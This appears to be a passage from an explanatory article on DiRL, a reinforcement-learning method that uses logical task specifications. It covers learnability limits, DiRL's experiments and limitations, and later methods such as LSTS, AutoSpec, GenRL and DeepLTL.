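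With unlimited time, always choosing a₂ in s₀ is certain to succeed in A and never succeeds in B, while always choosing a₁ does the reverse. But for any number of training samples, x can be small enough that the agent will almost certainly never reach s₁ during training. The algorithm then gets the same data in both environments and has no basis for choosing which policy to return.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, quantified this using a similar pair of environments, in which the informative transition has probability p. An algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. The minimum for 90% confidence (δ = 0.1) is about 1,600 samples when p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. They also proved that a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable exactly when some fixed number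 of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. Independently, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications, which require the agent never to do something.

A fixed time limit removes the obstacle, because tiny differences between environments can then make only tiny differences to the result. Suppose the agent in the example has 100 steps and x is one in a million. Even the right policy succeeds only about once in 10,000 runs, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. A time limit also lets the designer express the formula as a reward, and PAC algorithms exist for rewards over a fixed number of steps.

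SPECTRL tasks can have finite or infinite horizons. Yang and colleagues list the 2019 SPECTRL work as using learnable, finite-horizon objectives. The DiRL paper defines success over infinite trajectories, which makes "achieve" an unbounded reachability task, although its experiments use training runs of fixed length.

DiRL is not a PAC algorithm, even with a time limit. The positive results apply to environments with finitely many states and actions, while DiRL trains neural networks in continuous ones. More samples would not correct its choice of route either. In the example with X and Y, DiRL would return the 19% route even if it knew every edge probability exactly.

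### Restarts and fixed routes

Jothimurugan and colleagues name two limitations of DiRL. One is that it assumes it can restart the environment from any state it has already observed. To train S1 → S3, it places the agent in S1 at the start of each run. This is easy in many simulators, but a physical robot would have to get to S1 first.

The proposed solution is to run the already trained policies from the true start, retry whenever they fail, and begin training once the agent reaches the start of the next subtask. This gives starting states from the correct induced distribution, but it takes extra steps. The agent needs an average of about 1.1 attempts per training run if the path so far works 90% of the time, and 20 if it works 5% of the time.

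The other limitation is that DiRL returns a single route and follows it from every state. For example, a wall might divide a region in two, with the agent arriving on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40%. If one onward route works 95% of the time from the left and never from the right, and another does the reverse, the better fixed route succeeds 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of the time. A policy that chose the route based on which side the agent had reached would succeed 95% of the time.

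Jothimurugan and colleagues believe a modified algorithm could fix this, but they do not describe one. Jothimurugan's 2023 dissertation repeats both limitations and both replies. Ambadkar and colleagues later used automatic graph refinement to address regions whose states need different treatment.

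## How well does DiRL work, and what did later tests find?

In the original experiments, DiRL learned long tasks on which every competing method failed. Two other groups later found that it can waste training on unpromising subtasks and that it can fail when the user draws the subgoal regions too coarsely.

### The navigation experiments

Jothimurugan and colleagues ran most of their tests in two simulated buildings, with 9 and 16 rooms. The robot is a point that chooses a speed v and a direction θ at each step and moves by (v cos θ, v sin θ). Each edge policy is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. They trained the policies with augmented random search (ARS), which makes random changes to a network's weights and then adjusts the weights in the directions that earn the most reward.

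The five formulas for the 16-room building range from half a segment to four full segments. In half a segment, the agent goes to either of two corner rooms. In a full segment, it then continues to the room diagonally opposite. The agent must avoid obstacles throughout.

The researchers ran each formula 10 times. DiRL returns no policy until its search finishes, so they built its learning curve from complete runs with budgets from 6,000 to 72,000 episodes per edge. Each budget gave one point on the curve.

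DiRL learned all five formulas, both with every door open and with many doors blocked. None of the baselines got beyond one segment. The paper reports these results as curves, without a table of final success rates. Jothimurugan and colleagues reprint the curves for one to four segments in the tutorial, where the horizontal axes run to 4 million samples for one segment and about 17.5 million for four.

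The number of samples DiRL needed to reach a given success rate grew roughly linearly with the number of edges in the graph. The researchers attribute this to each subtask taking about the same number of steps to learn. The relationship can only be approximate, because longer routes need more reliable policies. To succeed 90% of the time overall, the agent must complete each stage about 95% of the time on a two-stage route and about 98.7% of the time on an eight-stage route.

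The 9-room tests show more clearly where the other methods failed. Most did reasonably well when the agent only had to reach the top-left or bottom-right corner, or reach the top-left corner while avoiding an obstacle. When the agent then had to continue to the top-right corner, and the route there from the bottom-right was blocked, every baseline failed except R-AVI, a hierarchical method that three of DiRL's authors had published earlier in 2021. R-AVI failed too when an obstacle also made the top-left corner harder to reach.

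### The robot arm

The third environment was Fetch, a simulated robot arm that picks up a block from a table. Each state has 25 numbers, compared with two for the rooms, and each action has four. The basic task has four subgoals in sequence: bring the open gripper near the block, hold the block, lift it, and move it to a goal position. The goal is random in one version and fixed in another. In a third, the agent lifts the block, chooses one of two pairs of positions, and visits both positions in that pair in order.

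Over five runs per task, DiRL learned all three tasks, while the baselines were ineffective. DiRL took somewhat longer to learn the version with a choice. According to the 2025 tutorial, it needed fewer than 400,000 samples in the pick-and-place environment. This is consistent with the experimental design, since training four edges for 2,000 episodes each, at 40 steps per episode, takes 320,000 steps.

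The first two arm tasks have only one route through the graph, so Dijkstra's algorithm makes no difference to the route. DiRL's advantage on them must come from splitting each task into separately trained pieces.

### Why the baselines failed, and whether the comparison was fair

The researchers attribute TLTL's failure to its lack of memory. They attribute the failures of the SPECTRL algorithm, QRM and HRM at least partly to a lack of planning over the stages. R-AVI plans, but it trains every edge policy several times with different distributions of starting states, whereas DiRL trains each one at most once. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not separate the causes. For example, none of them tests DiRL with its planning switched off.

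Some features of the comparison favoured the baselines. If an edge policy in DiRL trained on episodes of m steps, the baselines trained on episodes of m × d + c steps, where d is the length of the longest route and c is a small buffer. With 20-step episodes and eight stages, that is 160 steps plus the buffer, so the baselines had time to finish the whole task. The reward machines gave continuous rewards, which are easier to learn from than a single reward at the end. R-AVI received DiRL's abstract graph, and its curves included every run that reached the final region, even if the agent broke a safety rule on the way.

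The DiRL paper tested QRM and HRM with its own hand-written reward machines, so their results depend partly on how well those machines were written. R-AVI could run on only some of the tasks because it requires subgoal regions that do not overlap.

DiRL's largest advantage was probably its ability to restart the simulator from intermediate states. It can practise the eighth stage of a task without first completing the other seven. If the agent had to walk from the start each time, training on eight equally long stages in a row would take (1 + 2 + … + 8)/8 = 4.5 times as many steps, even if the agent never failed on the way. The total would grow with roughly the square of the number of stages, so the linear growth in the 2021 results depends on restarts. R-AVI also avoids walking from the start, because it assumes that it can sample starting states from any subgoal region.

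### LSTS and the fixed training budget

The first detailed criticism from another group was about DiRL's training budget. The user has to decide in advance how long to train each edge, which requires some idea of how hard the subtasks are. DiRL then uses the full amount on every edge it trains, even if the agent is making no progress. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative, LSTS, which uses the same graph but divides training into short bursts.

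After each burst on a subtask, LSTS updates a score for that subtask:

Q ← αg + (1 − α)Q.

Here g is the agent's average reward during the burst and α sets how quickly the score changes. LSTS usually trains the subtask with the highest score next, but sometimes picks one at random. When a policy succeeds often enough and has stopped improving, LSTS moves on to the edges that follow. It also drops any unfinished subtask that could only lead to a region the agent can already reach.

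The main test was a gridworld in which the agent must pick up either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal, always avoiding lava. One key is much farther from the door than the other. All the methods used the same underlying learning algorithm, and the results are averages over 10 trials:

| Method | Interactions with the environment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS | 2.72 million | 96% |
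| DiRL with a stopping rule | 4.06 million | 95% |
| DiRL | 5.47 million | 94% |
| QRM | 50 million | 5% |

The stopping rule ends training on an edge once its policy meets LSTS's standard for success and stability. This change alone closes about half the gap between DiRL and LSTS.

In Shukla and colleagues' table, LSTS reduces interactions by a factor of two compared with DiRL, although they write that it reduces them by "orders of magnitude" compared with a list of baselines that includes DiRL. The larger claim fits QRM better, since QRM had barely learned anything after 50 million interactions. The experiment, run by a different group and with sparse rewards, therefore also supports the 2021 finding that DiRL does far better than QRM on this kind of task.

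LSTS saves training by accepting the first route that works well enough, so it may miss a better route through a subtask it has dropped. Shukla and colleagues suggest training such subtasks less often instead of dropping them, so that the algorithm could eventually find the best policy.

They also tested a simulated wheeled robot with a camera and a simulated arm that pushes two objects. On the first task, LSTS reached the target success rate about 2 million interactions sooner than DiRL with the stopping rule, and on the second, 500,000 sooner. Their hardest task was a search-and-rescue problem with 24 possible routes. LSTS succeeded 87% of the time on it after 8.61 million interactions. Wasted training should matter most when there are many routes, but the published results for this task do not include DiRL.

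### AutoSpec and badly drawn regions

A better training schedule does not help if the subgoal regions themselves are the problem. Ambadkar and colleagues give the example of a nine-room building where the agent must pass through a middle region to reach the goal. Part of that region is a trap the agent can never escape. The formula is logically correct, but DiRL counts the first subtask as complete wherever the agent enters the region, including in the trap.

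Their system, AutoSpec, runs alongside a learning algorithm such as DiRL. When an edge policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec examines the agent's runs and tries four repairs in order:

- **SeqRefine** shrinks the target region to the part the agent has actually reached, and adds places where runs ended in failure to the area the agent must avoid. In separate nine-room tests, excluding an unreachable part of the goal raised success from 15% to 85%, and avoiding a dangerous passage raised it from 30% to 75%.
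- **AddRefine** takes the midpoints of successful runs and makes them a waypoint, which splits one long subtask into two. Success rose from 20% to 90%.
- **PastRefine** finds a boundary between the starting states that led to success and those that led to failure, then keeps only the good side. Success rose from 40% to 80%.
- **OrRefine** adds a detour through another region that already has an edge to the target. This let the agent succeed in a case where the direct edge never worked.

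PastRefine also makes DiRL less short-sighted, because the edge policy leading into the region is now trained to reach the part from which the agent can continue.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the repaired graph also satisfies the original formula. However, the repairs are not guaranteed to work, and they need data from successful runs. In one test, the agent had to cross a 100-room building, choosing twice between intermediate regions on the way to the goal. DiRL alone succeeded almost 0% of the time, and adding AutoSpec raised this to about 60%. With LSTS, the agent never reached the regions after the second choice, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to base a repair on.

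Ambadkar and colleagues attribute LSTS's poor result to the way it spreads training across many edges, which also makes it efficient in the gridworld. Short training may have contributed too. The policies in the AutoSpec experiments trained for roughly 80,000 to 120,000 steps, while LSTS had needed millions of interactions for the key-and-door task. Short training may also help explain DiRL's poor result, since its edge policies in the 2021 nine-room tests trained for up to 600,000 steps, though with a different learning algorithm.

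In a second 100-room test, the researchers placed the regions at random and gave each pair of neighbouring rooms a 50% chance of having a door between them. Across five such buildings, DiRL alone succeeded about 20% of the time. With AutoSpec, it succeeded about 60% of the time according to the main text, or about 50% according to the appendix. The usual bottleneck was a single edge out of a central region, and repairs there raised success from 10–15% to 50–70%. AutoSpec took 390 seconds on average, versus about 240 for DiRL alone, because it trained four to seven more edges.

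### Reusing what the agent has learned

DiRL learns to satisfy one formula at a time. If the user changes the task, DiRL builds a new graph and trains again, even if the new task resembles the old one. Later researchers have tried to avoid this retraining.

Bansal's group studies families of tasks that share a formula but have different regions or starting positions. Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, give the example of a robot arm that moves a tower one block at a time. Each move resembles the last, except that the arm picks up the block from lower on the old tower and places it higher on the new one. They used their method, GenRL, to train the robot on the first four blocks of an eight-block tower, and it could then move the other four without further training.

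GenRL builds on DiRL's abstract graph, which has the same vertices and edges for every task in a family. For each edge, GenRL learns a rule that turns the policy for one task into the policy for the next. In the simplest version, each weight w in the neural network becomes κ₁w + κ₀, where κ₁ and κ₀ are learned separately for every weight. Applying the rule repeatedly gives policies for later tasks. GenRL also learns which route to use for each task, because the best route can change within a family, for instance when the starting position moves closer to a different intermediate region.

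GenRL learns its rule from the combined rewards of all the training tasks, and these signals conflict more as tasks are added. A newer method, DIBS, avoids this by first training a separate "teacher" policy for each task and then fitting the rule to imitate the teachers. It also penalises large differences between the weights of neighbouring teachers, because very different networks can solve similar tasks, and no simple rule would connect them. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) reports that DIBS improves on GenRL by a factor of 3.82 in how well training scales and 6.19 in performance on unseen tasks.

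Other researchers keep the regions the same and change the formula. In *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning*, Xu and Fekri (2024) train an agent to carry out unseen SPECTRL formulas. A neural network takes the task graph as input, picks the next subtask and estimates the future reward. The policy that carries out the subtask receives this estimate, so it can account for later stages, which DiRL's edge policies cannot do. DeepLTL, a 2025 method by Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate, works with linear temporal logic (LTL) and trains one policy whose inputs include a numerical summary of a sequence of subgoals.

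Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, compared DeepLTL with four other methods for unseen LTL formulas. Their benchmark has 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments. In one of them, a robot must visit coloured zones in the right order and avoid others, and the zones move to new random positions at the start of each run. The success rates there were:

| Method | Formulas like those in training | Unfamiliar formulas |
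|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% |

GenZ-LTL, an earlier method from the same group, gives its policy only the current subgoal, so a long or unusual formula looks much like a familiar one. It also treats safety rules as hard constraints. Its success rate still fell as Guo and colleagues added more subgoals and more regions to avoid. GCRL-LTL is the closest of the five to DiRL because it searches a weighted graph for a sequence of subgoals, but its learned weights did not always lead to the best route.

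Guo and colleagues cite DiRL but do not test it. Their benchmark measures performance on new formulas without retraining, but DiRL would have to train from scratch for each one.
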